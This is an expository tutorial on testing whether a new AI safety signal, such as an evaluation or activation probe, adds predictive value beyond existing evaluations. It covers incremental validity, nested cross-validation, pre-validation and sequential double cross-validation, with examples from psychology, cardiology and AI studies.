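# Testing whether a new safety signal adds predictive value to existing evaluations

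## What does it mean for a new safety signal to add predictive value?

Companies that develop AI models test them for unwanted behaviour, such as inventing facts, helping with dangerous requests or deceiving the user about what the model has done. Most of these tests produce a number, and a *safety signal* is any such number that somebody hopes will predict unwanted behaviour. It may be the result of an evaluation (a set of tasks with a rule for marking them) or the output of an activation probe (a small classifier that reads values from the model's internal computations). Developers already have many safety signals to choose from. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) includes 39 safety benchmarks in its comparison of public benchmarks.

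The *baseline battery* is the set of scores a developer has before considering a new signal. The *outcome* is the failure those scores should predict, and it has to be recorded separately from them. Psychologists call a failure to keep the two separate criterion contamination. Hunsley and Meyer's *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* gives the example of teachers who rate their pupils' intelligence after seeing the pupils' test results. The test then predicts the ratings very well because the teachers had the results in mind. A language model that grades both the new evaluation and the outcome could cause a similar problem. Desai and colleagues found that a shared language-model judge predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

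Testing a new signal requires a table in which each row holds the battery's scores, the new signal and the outcome. The *unit of observation* is what each row represents.

A row can be a single interaction. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked two small open models cybersecurity questions and treated each answer as a row. The outcome was whether the answer was wrong, and the new signal came from a probe on the model's hidden states (its internal values). The battery covered what they could collect without looking inside the model: the answer, its wording, the prompt, and how confident and consistent the model was.

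A row can also be a whole model. Desai and colleagues scored 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including capability tests. Using these scores to test added predictive value would still require an outcome for every model, such as its rate of confirmed failures in use.

A row can also be a category of failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations from an earlier model, had a newer model write the next reply in each, and counted the misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they compared the resulting forecast rates in 20 categories with the rates in real traffic.

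The choice of unit largely determines the sample size, which could be more than 8,000 answers per model (as in one of Li and colleagues' two tasks), 53 models, or 20 categories. It also determines what the result can show. A probe that separates one model's good answers from its bad ones may be useless for deciding which of two models is safer to release, and collecting more answers from that one model won't help.

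### Three questions

A study of a new signal can ask any of these:

1. Does the signal predict failures on its own?
2. Does it predict them better than the baseline battery does?
3. Does the battery predict them better with the signal included than without it?

Only the third question concerns *added predictive value*, which is how much adding the signal to the battery improves predictions on new cases. The three answers can differ substantially, even within one experiment.

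Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried to predict whether a small language model would solve grade-school maths problems. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen non-failure, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A battery of surface features, namely the length of the solution and the model's confidence in its words, reached 0.731. A probe on the hidden states reached 0.745. So the probe did predict on its own, and it beat the battery by a margin too small to care about. A reader who stopped there might conclude that the probe was a costlier way of learning the same thing. But the two together reached 0.797, a gain of 0.066 over the battery, so each must have held something that the other lacked. (The numbers are good for showing how the questions come apart and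 for little else. Kirin later found that the point at which the test cut off each solution's text depended on the correct answer, and that many answers counted as wrong had only run out of room.)

Li and colleagues found the reverse. Their probes detected errors better in a recall task, where the model had to produce the identifier of a known attack technique or software weakness, than in a multiple-choice task. Yet adding hidden states raised the AUROC for error detection by only 0.0016 and 0.0040 for the two models in the recall task, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 in the multiple-choice task. A recall answer counted as an error if the identifier did not exist, and for one of the models the identifier alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.98, so even a very good probe could add almost nothing.

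A new signal can catch far fewer failures than the existing battery of evaluations and still be worth adding. Suppose the battery catches 90 of 100 failures and the signal catches only 15, but ten of those are failures the battery missed. Together they catch all 100, so the signal adds a lot of predictive value, provided that it raises few false alarms.

Published comparisons often stop at the second question. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with forecasts based on prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before, and with a no-change forecast that assumed each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories. This result helps a developer choose between the two methods if it can use only one. It doesn't show whether combining them would beat the no-change forecast alone, which a developer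 that already has the previous model's rates would want to know.

The answer to the third question always depends on what is in the battery. On 599 synthetic logic questions, Kirin found that hidden states added 0.095 to the surface features. When the battery included the number of proof steps each question needs and the length of its prompt, the gain fell to 0.032, and its 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) included zero. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) showed in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that even a battery with the right contents can mislead if its scores are noisy.

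### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists call the third question one of *incremental validity*. In the 1950s, some of them began to argue that a new hiring test should improve on the best available methods. Hunsley and Meyer credit Lee Sechrest with first setting out the concept, in 1963. At the time, the usual evidence for a test was that it agreed with other measures of the same trait and disagreed with measures of different ones. Sechrest argued that a test meant for practical use must also improve on predictions from information that clinicians collect anyway, or at least from a brief case history, simple biographical facts and a short interview. Preferably, it would also improve on simpler and cheaper tests.

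Few researchers studied this at first. Howard Garb's 1984 review of the clinical literature found only 32 qualifying studies. In that review, giving clinicians videotapes of an interview in addition to the transcripts did not improve their judgements, so richer data does not necessarily help. Research on hiring went further, probably because employers have a clear outcome and money at stake. Hunsley and Meyer cite an analysis in which tests of general mental ability correlated at 0.51 with job performance, and combining them with samples of actual work raised the correlation to 0.63.

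They also cite the psychologist Anne Anastasi's caution that when an event is very rare or very common, almost any valid test may add some predictive value, but probably very little. Failures of released AI models can be very rare. The least accurate of Williams and colleagues' forecasts for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour that occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 cases.

Medicine faced the same question with blood tests, scans and genes. Cardiologists had known for decades that cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking and diabetes predict heart disease, and they used these factors in practice. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) recounts how many new assays and genetic markers then appeared, and researchers argued over whether they improved prediction. The American Heart Association responded with criteria, which *From Risk Markers to Preventive Action* lists in order: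 proof of concept, validation in independent populations, evidence that the marker adds information beyond the standard ones, effects on treatment and outcomes, and finally cost-effectiveness.

The association's current version is *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models* (Khan, Greenland and colleagues, 2026). Khan and colleagues first ask whether a marker is associated with later disease and how well it separates people who fall ill from people who do not. They then ask whether it improves on established risk scores. They use the C-statistic, which is the same as the AUROC for a yes-or-no outcome. Calcium in the coronary arteries, measured by a scan, adds 0.09 to the C-statistic of a standard risk calculator (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.13), while non-HDL cholesterol adds less than 0.01. Khan and colleagues still list cholesterol among the causes of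 heart disease that doctors treat, so a signal can track a real cause of failure and add almost nothing to prediction.

Researchers in medicine skip the third question too. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* reviewed studies of blood markers in patients who had had a blocked artery opened. Very few of those studies reported whether a marker improved an existing risk model.

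### How overlap limits the gain

With two predictors and a linear model, simple algebra gives the answer to the third question. Treat the whole battery as one score. Let r₁ be its correlation with the outcome, r₂ the new signal's correlation with the outcome, and r₁₂ the correlation between the battery and the signal. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that a regression accounts for. The battery alone gives R² = r₁². Both predictors together give

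R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2·r₁·r₂·r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

The formula is easier to trust after taking it apart. Put all three variables on a standard scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and subtract from the new signal whatever the battery already predicts about it. The remainder has variance 1 − r₁₂², and its covariance with the outcome is r₂ − r₁·r₁₂. The squared correlation between remainder and outcome is therefore

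gain in R² = (r₂ − r₁·r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

Adding r₁² to this gives back the first formula. (The square root of the gain, taken with the sign of r₂ − r₁·r₁₂, is the semipartial correlation, which Hunsley and Meyer suggest as a measure of incremental validity.)

Now take a battery with r₁ = 0.6, which accounts for 0.36 of the variance, and a new signal with r₂ = 0.5. On its own the signal accounts for 0.25, and most people would call that promising. What it adds depends on the overlap:

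| Correlation between signal and battery (r₁₂) | R² with both | Gain over the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.610 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 | 0.510 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.413 | 0.053 |
| 0.7 | 0.373 | 0.013 |

The signal predicts equally well on its own in every row, but it adds about twelve times as much predictive value at an overlap of 0.2 as at 0.7. It adds none when r₂ = r₁·r₁₂, which here means an overlap of about 0.83.

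Overlap on this scale is a realistic worry. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model, yet its accuracy scores rank models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do. A developer whose battery already contains reasoning scores should therefore expect a high r₁₂ for BBQ. Desai and colleagues had no outcome to predict, so r₁ and r₂ remain unknown, and their results can't show how much BBQ would add.

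A signal can add predictive value even if it doesn't predict failure by itself. If r₂ is zero and the signal correlates at 0.5 with the battery, adding it raises R² from 0.36 to 0.48. Statisticians call such a predictor a suppressor. For example, a battery score might reflect both real risk and the length of a model's answers, even though length is unrelated to failure. Adding a measure of length lets the regression subtract the irrelevant part of the score. A developer that discards every signal with no predictive power of its own will therefore occasionally discard a useful one.

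### Why the gain must hold on new cases

The table assumes that the analyst knows the true correlations. In practice, the analyst estimates them from a sample, which biases the comparison towards the new signal.

Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors in the sample. When a predictor is added, the regression can always set its coefficient to zero and keep the old fit, so the in-sample R² cannot fall. It nearly always rises, because even a column of random numbers will correlate slightly with the outcome by chance. With 53 rows, the number of models Desai and colleagues had, and a one-score battery with an R² of 0.36, a random column adds 0.64/51 on average, or about 0.013. That is as much as the real but redundant signal contributed at an overlap of 0.7. Ten random columns add about 0.125.

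This is *overfitting*, which happens when a model fits chance patterns in its sample and then predicts new cases worse than its fit suggested. The usual check is *cross-validation*. The analyst divides the rows into five parts, for example, fits the model on four of them and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every row has a prediction from a model that was not fitted on it. These are called *out-of-fold predictions*. An R² computed from them can fall when a useless signal is added to the battery. It can even be negative, which means the model predicted worse than guessing the average outcome every time.

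Cross-validation draws all its cases from one dataset. Khan and colleagues also want external validation, which means applying the finished prediction model to different people without changing its coefficients. They cite a review of 1,382 models for predicting cardiovascular disease, 58% of which had never been externally validated. For AI, the natural equivalent of testing on different people is testing on a later generation of AI models.

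Regularised regression reduces overfitting by penalising large coefficients during fitting. *Ridge* regression adds a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error it minimises, which shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. The *lasso* uses the sum of their absolute values instead, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. When two predictors overlap heavily, ridge tends to share the weight between them, while the lasso may keep one and drop the other largely by chance, so a zero from the lasso is weak evidence that a signal is redundant. The constant also needs tuning, and doing this without biasing the performance estimate takes a second loop of cross-validation inside the first.

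Even a gain on out-of-fold predictions may be due to chance. The *null hypothesis* is that the new signal adds no predictive value beyond the battery. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the signal as the one observed, assuming the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

Williams and colleagues' comparison of the simulation with the provoking prompts shows how such a number is calculated, though their null hypothesis was that the simulation forecast no better than its rival. They could compare the two methods in nine categories. If the methods were equally good, each category's difference could as easily have gone the other way. The test therefore flips the signs of the nine differences in all 512 possible patterns and counts how many produce an average that favours the simulation at least as strongly as the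 actual average. Here 24 patterns did, giving a p-value of 0.0469. Against the no-change forecast, across all 20 categories, the p-value was 0.6567. A value that high gives no reason to think the simulation is better, but it doesn't establish that the two are equally good, because a test with only 20 categories could easily miss a modest real advantage.

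## How does nested cross-validation keep tuning from inflating the result?

Cross-validation gives a fair estimate of error for a model whose settings the analyst fixed in advance, but usually some settings are still to be chosen. A language model computes its output in a sequence of layers, each with its own activations, so someone testing an activation probe has to choose which layer to read from, as well as a penalty for the regression. Running cross-validation with every option and keeping the one with the lowest error is a sensible way to choose, but that error is too low to report.

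### Why the lowest error is too low

*Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) explains the problem with a simple case. Suppose k settings all have the same true error, and each cross-validated estimate is as likely to fall below it as above it. If the estimates are independent, the lowest one falls below the true error with probability 1 − (1/2)ᵏ, which is 97% for five settings and nearly 100% for 20. Real estimates aren't independent, because neighbouring penalties give similar predictions. This makes the bias milder, but it is always towards underestimating the error.

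How much tuning inflates the result depends on how noisy the error estimates are. With 40 cases and a true error of 50%, a cross-validated error has a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent estimates would average about 35%.

Varma and Simon found a similar effect in a simulation. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 cases in each of two classes and 6,000 features unrelated to class. No classifier can do better than 50% on such data. When they tuned a shrunken centroids classifier by choosing the amount of shrinkage with the lowest cross-validated error, that error averaged 37.8%. In 18.5% of the datasets it was below 30%, low enough that many researchers would have been willing to publish it. For a support vector machine with two settings to tune, the average was 41.7%. On 20,000 new cases, both classifiers were wrong half the time.

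When Varma and Simon put the tuning inside a second loop, the error estimate for shrunken centroids rose to 54.2% on data with no signal. The excess over 50% more likely comes from leaving out one case at a time than from training on 39 cases instead of 40, which is their explanation. The number of training cases makes no difference when there is no signal, but removing a case from a balanced dataset leaves 19 of its class and 20 of the other, which tilts the classifier towards the wrong answer. On data where ten of the features differed between the classes, the nested estimate was 35.3% and the true error was 32.0%.

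Choosing features on the full dataset can inflate accuracy more than tuning on it does. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, also used pure noise, with 50 features and between 20 and 1,000 cases. When they selected features and tuned the classifier on all the data before cross-validating, accuracy was well above the 50% expected by chance in small samples and still above it with 1,000 cases. With nested cross-validation, accuracy stayed at chance for every sample size.

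They then tried leaving only one of the two steps outside the folds. With feature selection outside, accuracy was significantly above chance at every sample size. With only the tuning outside, it was above chance at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine, but at 2% for a logistic regression with a ridge or lasso penalty. So an analyst who tunes only the penalty in a penalised regression may see little bias, while one who also selects layers and features faces a greater risk of it. According to *Molecular signatures from omics data*, the apparent error can fall to zero even with random labels if there are enough features to choose from.

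Vabalas and colleagues also looked at 55 published studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Studies with smaller samples tended to report higher accuracy (the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size was −0.70). This pattern would appear if validation were leaky or if journals published small studies only when the results were impressive, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

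Subtracting one model's error from another's usually doesn't cancel the bias from tuning, because a new signal brings new choices with it. The baseline battery might need only a penalty, chosen from 20 values. Adding a probe that could read any of 32 layers makes 640 combinations of penalty and layer. The lowest of 640 noisy errors will tend to be further below the true error than the lowest of 20, so a worthless probe can appear to improve on the battery.

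### The two loops

The remedy is to keep the rows that measure the error away from every choice. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* credits the statistician Mervyn Stone with first clearly separating cross-validation for choosing a model from cross-validation for assessing it. Nested cross-validation does both, one inside the other. With five folds (parts of the data) in each loop and 20 candidate penalties, it goes like this:

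1. Divide the rows into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining rows into five inner folds.
3. For each penalty, cross-validate the regression on the inner folds, which takes five fits, and note the average error.
4. Take the penalty with the lowest average error and refit the regression with it on all the rows outside the outer fold.
5. Predict the outcomes in the outer fold and store the predictions.
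6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for each of the other outer folds.

Every row now has an out-of-fold prediction from a model whose coefficients and penalty were chosen without using that row's outcome. The analyst computes the reported error from these predictions. The lowest inner error still underestimates the model's error on new data, but this doesn't affect the reported result because the inner error isn't part of it.

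The five outer folds may lead to five different penalties, which is fine because the result describes the whole procedure, including the tuning. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* similarly explains that the error rate from ordinary cross-validation describes the method of building a model, and that the model for future use is the one built from all the samples. After nested cross-validation, the analyst gets that model by running the inner loop once more on the full dataset.

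Any step that learns from the rows belongs inside the training folds. To scale the scores, for example, the analyst should compute each score's mean and standard deviation from the training rows, then apply them to the rows left out. The choice of layer belongs in the inner loop, along with the choice of penalty. So does feature construction, such as compressing thousands of activations into ten components or setting a threshold above which an answer counts as suspicious.

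Probe training is the easiest step to leave out of the nesting by mistake. Suppose an analyst trains a probe on all 2,000 answers, labelled right or wrong, and then puts its scores into a properly nested regression. Because the probe was trained on the outcome of every row, its scores will look better on these answers than on new ones, and nesting the regression can't correct that. The analyst has to retrain the probe for each outer fold without using that fold. Within the training rows, the regression should also receive out-of-fold probe scores, or it will give the probe too much weight. If the probe was trained earlier on unrelated data, the analyst can compute its scores once for all rows.

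This procedure assumes that rows are unrelated. If some are rewordings of the same scenario, both loops need to keep all versions of that scenario in the same fold.

### The cost, and when to skip it

Each outer fold takes 5 × 20 = 100 inner fits and one refit, so the five outer folds take 505 fits. Choosing among 32 layers too raises this to 16,005. Measuring added predictive value takes two stages, one without the new signal and one with it, so it needs 1,010 fits with a fixed layer. A permutation test that repeats both stages for each of 1,000 shuffles needs about a million. At a hundredth of a second per fit, a million fits take less than three hours on one processor. At a minute per fit, which is possible if each one involves retraining a probe, they take almost two years.

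Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, argue that people often don't need the outer loop. They tuned 12 classification algorithms on 115 real datasets, once with nested cross-validation and once with a single loop that both tuned the settings and supplied the reported accuracy. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, or 71% when choosing among the three strongest. When the picks differed, their accuracy on held-out data typically differed by less than the error of the estimates.

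This is good evidence about choosing a classifier. The choice depends only on which estimate is highest, so a bias that affects all the candidates equally does no harm. If two candidates are nearly tied, picking the wrong one has little effect on performance. Measuring a gain is different because the size of the difference is the result. If the true gain is zero, a small bias can account for the entire measured gain.

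Wainer and Cawley say their conclusion doesn't apply to a scientist who wants to show that one algorithm is better than another. In their data, gradient boosting ranked first on average with a single loop but third with nested cross-validation. They suspect the single loop favored it because it had one more setting to tune than its two closest rivals. They also make an exception for algorithms with many settings, citing an earlier comparison between a simple classifier and one with a separate setting for every feature. The classifier with more settings had the lower error in a single loop. With nesting, the simple one was significantly better on seven of 13 datasets and significantly worse on one. Similarly, a battery plus a tunable probe has more settings to tune than the battery alone.

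For ridge regression, there is a cheaper option than dropping the outer loop. With a fixed penalty, ridge predictions have the form ŷ = Hy, where the matrix H depends on the predictors and the penalty but not on the outcomes. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, restate a known identity for the errors in a fold F that the analyst leaves out:

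errors in F = (I − H_FF)⁻¹ (y_F − ŷ_F)

Here ŷ comes from a fit that includes the fold, H_FF is the block of H for the fold's rows, and I is the identity matrix. One fit per penalty gives all five inner errors. This cuts the total from 505 fits to 100, because each outer fold needs only 20, one of which also serves as the refit. The formula requires squared error and a linear model, so it doesn't cover the lasso or logistic regression, and it is no longer exact if the analyst recalculates the scaling in every inner fold.

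### The other nested cross-validation

Cao and Stringer's own contribution, published in September 2026, speeds up a different procedure that is also called nested cross-validation. That procedure, from Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, estimates how far a cross-validated error may be from the truth and has nothing to do with tuning. Because "used nested cross-validation" can refer to either procedure, readers should check which one a study used.

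Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error of the models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size, rather than the error of the model just fitted, as most people assume. For ordinary least squares with normally distributed noise, they prove that, for given predictor values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's actual error. This is because the actual error depends on the estimated coefficients, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, and the coefficients and residuals are independent in this setting. The cross-validated error therefore does not tend to be higher when an unlucky sample produces bad coefficients. With regularisation, they find only a weak connection between the two errors.

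The average error over samples seems to be the right measure for deciding whether a kind of signal is worth collecting. A developer who wants the error of one particular fitted model needs new rows of data.

The usual way to get a confidence interval is to take the standard deviation of the rows' errors and divide it by √n, as if the errors were independent. They aren't, because each row also helps to train the models that predict the other rows. Let a₁ be the variance of a single row's error, a₂ the covariance between two rows in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between two rows in different folds. With n rows and K folds, the variance of the average error is

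[a₁ + (n/K − 1)·a₂ + (n − n/K)·a₃] / n

The usual interval leaves out the last two terms, which are typically positive. With 90 rows and ten folds, a₃ is multiplied by 81, so even if it is only about 1% of a₁, it nearly doubles the variance.

Bates and colleagues simulated this case with 90 rows, 1,000 predictors (four of which mattered), and a logistic regression with a fixed lasso penalty. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate.

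A single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of the missing terms, so Bates and colleagues repeat it on parts of the data. They set one fold aside, cross-validate on the rest, and compare the estimate with the average error on the held-out fold. The squared difference reflects both the error of the estimate and the noise from having only a few rows in that fold. They subtract the noise, which is easy to estimate, and average the remainder over all the folds and many random divisions of the data. In the 90-row setting, intervals built this way missed the true error about 13% of the time.

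Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, adapted the method to the concordance index, a measure similar to the AUROC for survival data. Such measures need special treatment because they compare pairs of rows, so there are no per-row errors to average.

With five folds and the suggested 200 random divisions, the method takes 3,000 fits. Tuning each fit over 20 penalties with five inner folds raises the total to 303,000. For squared error and ridge or similar linear methods with a fixed penalty, Cao and Stringer use the identity above to replace the 3,000 fits with one fit and some matrix algebra. This is clearly faster when the number of folds grows with the number of rows. By their count of arithmetic operations, with 100 rows and ten predictors, the formula takes less work than refitting at ten folds but more at five.

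### Intervals for a gain

A study of added predictive value needs a confidence interval for the difference between two errors. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) provides one. For each row, the analyst takes the loss of the battery alone, such as its squared error, and subtracts the loss of the battery with the new signal. The average of these differences is the gain, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √n, where n is the number of rows. The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level declares an improvement if the gain is more than 1.645 standard errors.

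Apart from a trivial detail, this is the same interval that Bates and colleagues found too narrow. The two results are compatible because they concern different targets and sample sizes. Bayle and colleagues' interval is for the average error of the particular models fitted during cross-validation, and its guarantee holds only as the sample grows. In their experiments, which used between 700 and 11,000 rows, the test kept its false positive rate below 5% and detected real differences more often than the popular alternatives did. The guarantee and the experiments provide little evidence about how the method would perform on a table of 53 models.

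The guarantee also depends on *loss stability*. Replacing one training row with a new one changes the loss on a test row, and γ is the mean square of that change after subtracting the change in the average loss. γ has to shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the loss across test rows. A single model often meets this condition easily, because noise in the outcomes keeps σ² well above zero. In a comparison, the loss is the difference between two models' losses. If the models predict almost the same thing, most of the noise cancels, so σ² is tiny and γ has to be even smaller.

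Bayle and colleagues saw the effect when they made a neural network less stable by weakening its regularisation, and a random forest less stable by growing deeper trees. Every test they tried then gave more than 5% false positives, except one based on a single split into training and test rows. However, the intervals for each model's own error remained good.

Three of them, Bayle, Janson and Mackey, later proved in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) that this can happen to very ordinary methods. They compare two lasso regressions with slightly different penalties, on ideal data with independent predictors and normal noise. The interval's guarantee applies only if the ratio nγ/σ² approaches zero. Each lasso meets this condition on its own, but for the difference between them the ratio grows at least as fast as √n. In their simulations, the intervals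 for the difference contained the true value far less often than they should have, and collecting more data doesn't solve the problem.

A useless new signal creates a similar situation because regularised regression gives it a small weight, so the predictions with and without it are nearly the same. The theorem is about two penalties applied to the same predictors, so it doesn't prove that the interval fails when the analyst adds a predictor, but it is still a good reason not to rely on this interval when the gain is small. A single split into training and test rows is safer, though it detects fewer real gains. A permutation test avoids the variance formula by repeating the analysis on shuffled data.

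## How is the contribution of a second set of predictors measured after the first?

Nested cross-validation gives held-out predictions from one set of predictors, but measuring added predictive value involves two sets, often of very different sizes. A developer might have a dozen scores for each answer and want to know whether adding the model's activations, which run to thousands of numbers, improves the predictions. A regression on all the columns with a single penalty would shrink the coefficients of the dozen trusted scores as strongly as those of the thousands of noisy activations.

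Biostatisticians faced this problem once microarrays let them measure the activity of thousands of genes in one sample. Doctors already had a few good predictors, such as a patient's age and the size of the tumour, and wanted to know what the gene measurements added to them.

### Pre-validation

If an analyst fits a model that predicts relapse from gene activity, then enters its predictions into a second regression on the same patients alongside age and tumour size, the gene predictions will look far too good. The same happens with the scores of a probe trained on every row. In *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference*, Gross, Taylor and Tibshirani (2015) simulated this with gene data unrelated to the outcome, and a test that should have given 5% false positives gave 99.9%.

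Tibshirani and Efron proposed *pre-validation* in 2002 to remove this advantage. The analyst instead uses the gene model's out-of-fold predictions as a single column in a regression with the clinical predictors. If that column's coefficient is significantly above zero, the analyst concludes that the genes add predictive value. In Gross and colleagues' simulation, pre-validation cut the false positives to 8%.

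*A Study of Pre-validation* (Höfling and Tibshirani, 2008) applied the method to 78 breast cancer patients with 4,918 gene measurements and six clinical predictors. A model using the 70 genes most correlated with prognosis had a p-value of about 0.0001 without pre-validation and 0.015 with it. For a logistic regression with a lasso penalty, pre-validation raised the p-value from 0.00005 to 0.135. The results also depended on how the patients were divided into folds. The 70-gene model's p-value was below 0.05 in 66 of 100 random divisions.

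Höfling and Tibshirani also proved that the ordinary test on a pre-validated column is biased. Each patient's outcome helps train the models that predict the other patients' outcomes, so the rows of the final regression aren't independent, although the test assumes they are.

They prove this for ordinary regression with p useless predictors, leaving out one row at a time. If there are no clinical predictors, then as the sample grows the t-statistic approaches

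(C − p) / √C

where C is the sum of p squared independent standard normal variables. An ordinary t-statistic would approach a standard normal variable. With five useless predictors, this formula implies that a one-sided test at the 5% level gives 6.8% false positives, and with very many predictors the rate approaches 12%. Collecting more rows doesn't help. With clinical predictors in the final regression, the formula is more complicated, but the limit is still not normal. In their simulations of various models, the rate ranged from 2.5% to 12.6%, so the bias can go either way. They recommend a permutation test instead.

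Their theory assumes that the new predictors are unrelated to the old ones when the null hypothesis is true. This leaves out a very common case, in which a new signal predicts failure only because it overlaps with the battery. In *Pre-validation Revisited*, Shang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) allow for this overlap. In their null model, the outcome depends on the old predictors alone, and each new predictor is a mixture of the old ones plus noise. They derive the limiting distribution of the t-statistic for least squares and ridge regression. This distribution depends on the overlap, the strength of the old predictors and the noise. In their simulations, the normal approximation was worst when the old predictors were weak or the overlap was high.

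The lasso has no such formula, so Shang and colleagues simulate the null distribution. They regress the outcome on the old predictors, then create new outcomes by adding randomly resampled residuals to the fitted values. They rerun the whole procedure on many sets of outcomes created this way. In nine simulated settings, a test at the 5% level had a false positive rate between 0% and 7%. The first regression has no penalty, so this method suits a short battery of evaluations better than a long one.

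### Holding the baseline fixed

Boulesteix and Hothorn (2010), in *Testing the additional predictive value of high-dimensional molecular data*, object to pre-validation for a different reason. The analyst builds the gene model without looking at the clinical predictors, so the model will mostly pick up the strongest patterns in the gene data, which the clinical predictors may already cover. It can then miss a weaker pattern that would have added new information. Similarly, if most wrong answers come from long questions, a probe trained to predict wrong answers might learn to detect question length, which the battery already records.

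They reverse the order by first fitting a logistic regression to the clinical predictors. They then use each patient's predicted log-odds as an *offset*, a term whose coefficient stays fixed at 1 while they fit the gene model. They fit this model by boosting, which starts from the offset and improves the fit in small steps. Each step selects the gene that best fits what is still unexplained and adds a tenth of that gene's estimated effect. The gene model can therefore explain only what the clinical regression left unexplained.

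This made a big difference on the same breast cancer data. Without the clinical offset, p-values for the genes were between 0.006 and 0.010, depending on the number of steps. With it, they were between 0.289 and 0.493. So the genes predicted prognosis, but there was no evidence that they added to the six clinical predictors. With only 78 patients, the test could easily have missed a modest contribution. In a second dataset, on leukaemia, some evidence for the genes remained after including the offset. The p-values were between 0.015 and 0.061 with the offset, and between 0.013 and 0.136 without it.

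If a published risk score exists, Boulesteix and Hothorn use it as the offset and skip the first regression. A developer with a fixed formula for combining its evaluations, calibrated on earlier models, could do the same. *Allowing for mandatory covariates in boosting estimation of sparse high-dimensional survival models* (Binder and Schumacher, 2008) instead puts both sets of predictors into one boosted model but exempts the clinical predictors from the penalty. The clinical coefficients can then change as genes enter the model, which an offset prevents.

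Boulesteix and Hothorn compute each patient's offset from a regression fitted to all the patients, including that one. This does little harm with six clinical predictors. With many existing evaluations and few rows of data, however, the fitted values follow the outcomes too closely and leave too little for the new signal to explain.

### Two stages of nested cross-validation

Rodríguez-Girondo, Salo and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential double cross-validation for assessment of added predictive ability*, combine the offset with out-of-fold predictions, so that both sets of predictors can be large. With a battery and a new set of signals, their procedure is:

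1. Run nested cross-validation with the battery alone, and store the out-of-fold predictions p₁.
2. Subtract them from the outcomes to get the residuals, e = y − p₁.
3. Run nested cross-validation again with the new signals as predictors and e as the outcome, and store the out-of-fold predictions p₂.
4. Use p₁ + p₂ as the combined prediction.

Predicting the residuals is the same as predicting the outcome with p₁ as an offset. Each stage can use either ridge or the lasso.

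The procedure still leaks a little information about held-out outcomes. When stage two holds out a row, it trains on the residuals of the other rows, and many of those residuals came from stage-one models trained on data that included the held-out row's outcome. Repeating stage one inside each outer training set would prevent this, but it would take several times as much computation. The leak probably has little effect on the estimates, but it is another reason not to use an ordinary t-test.

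Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues then define three measures. With ȳ as the average outcome in the training folds, they are

Q²(battery) = Σ(p₁ − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Q²(new | battery) ≈ Σp₂² / Σ(y − p₁)²

Q²(both) = Σ(p₁ + p₂ − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

The sums run over all rows. The middle formula is approximate because it treats the average residual as zero. Q²(battery) should be the share of the outcome's variation that the battery predicts, and Q²(new | battery) the share of the remaining variation that the new signals predict. Because its denominator is the remaining variation, Q²(new | battery) can be large even if the new signals predict little of the total variation. If the battery predicts 90% of the total, a Q²(new | battery) of 0.5 corresponds to only 5% of the total.

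### The Finnish study

Rodríguez-Girondo and colleagues give an example using data on 248 people from the Helsinki area. Researchers took blood samples in 2007 and recorded body mass index seven years later. The samples provided 137 metabolites, mostly types of fat, and 7,380 measures of gene expression (how active each gene is). The first analysis started with the metabolites because they are cheaper to measure and were likely to be better predictors. A second analysis reversed the order.

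| Method | First set | Q² of first set | Q² of second set given first | Q² of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Metabolites | 0.305 | 0.071 | 0.415 |
| Ridge | Gene expression | 0.092 | 0.194 | 0.327 |
| Lasso | Metabolites | 0.343 | 0.090 | 0.458 |
| Lasso | Gene expression | 0.277 | 0.102 | 0.453 |

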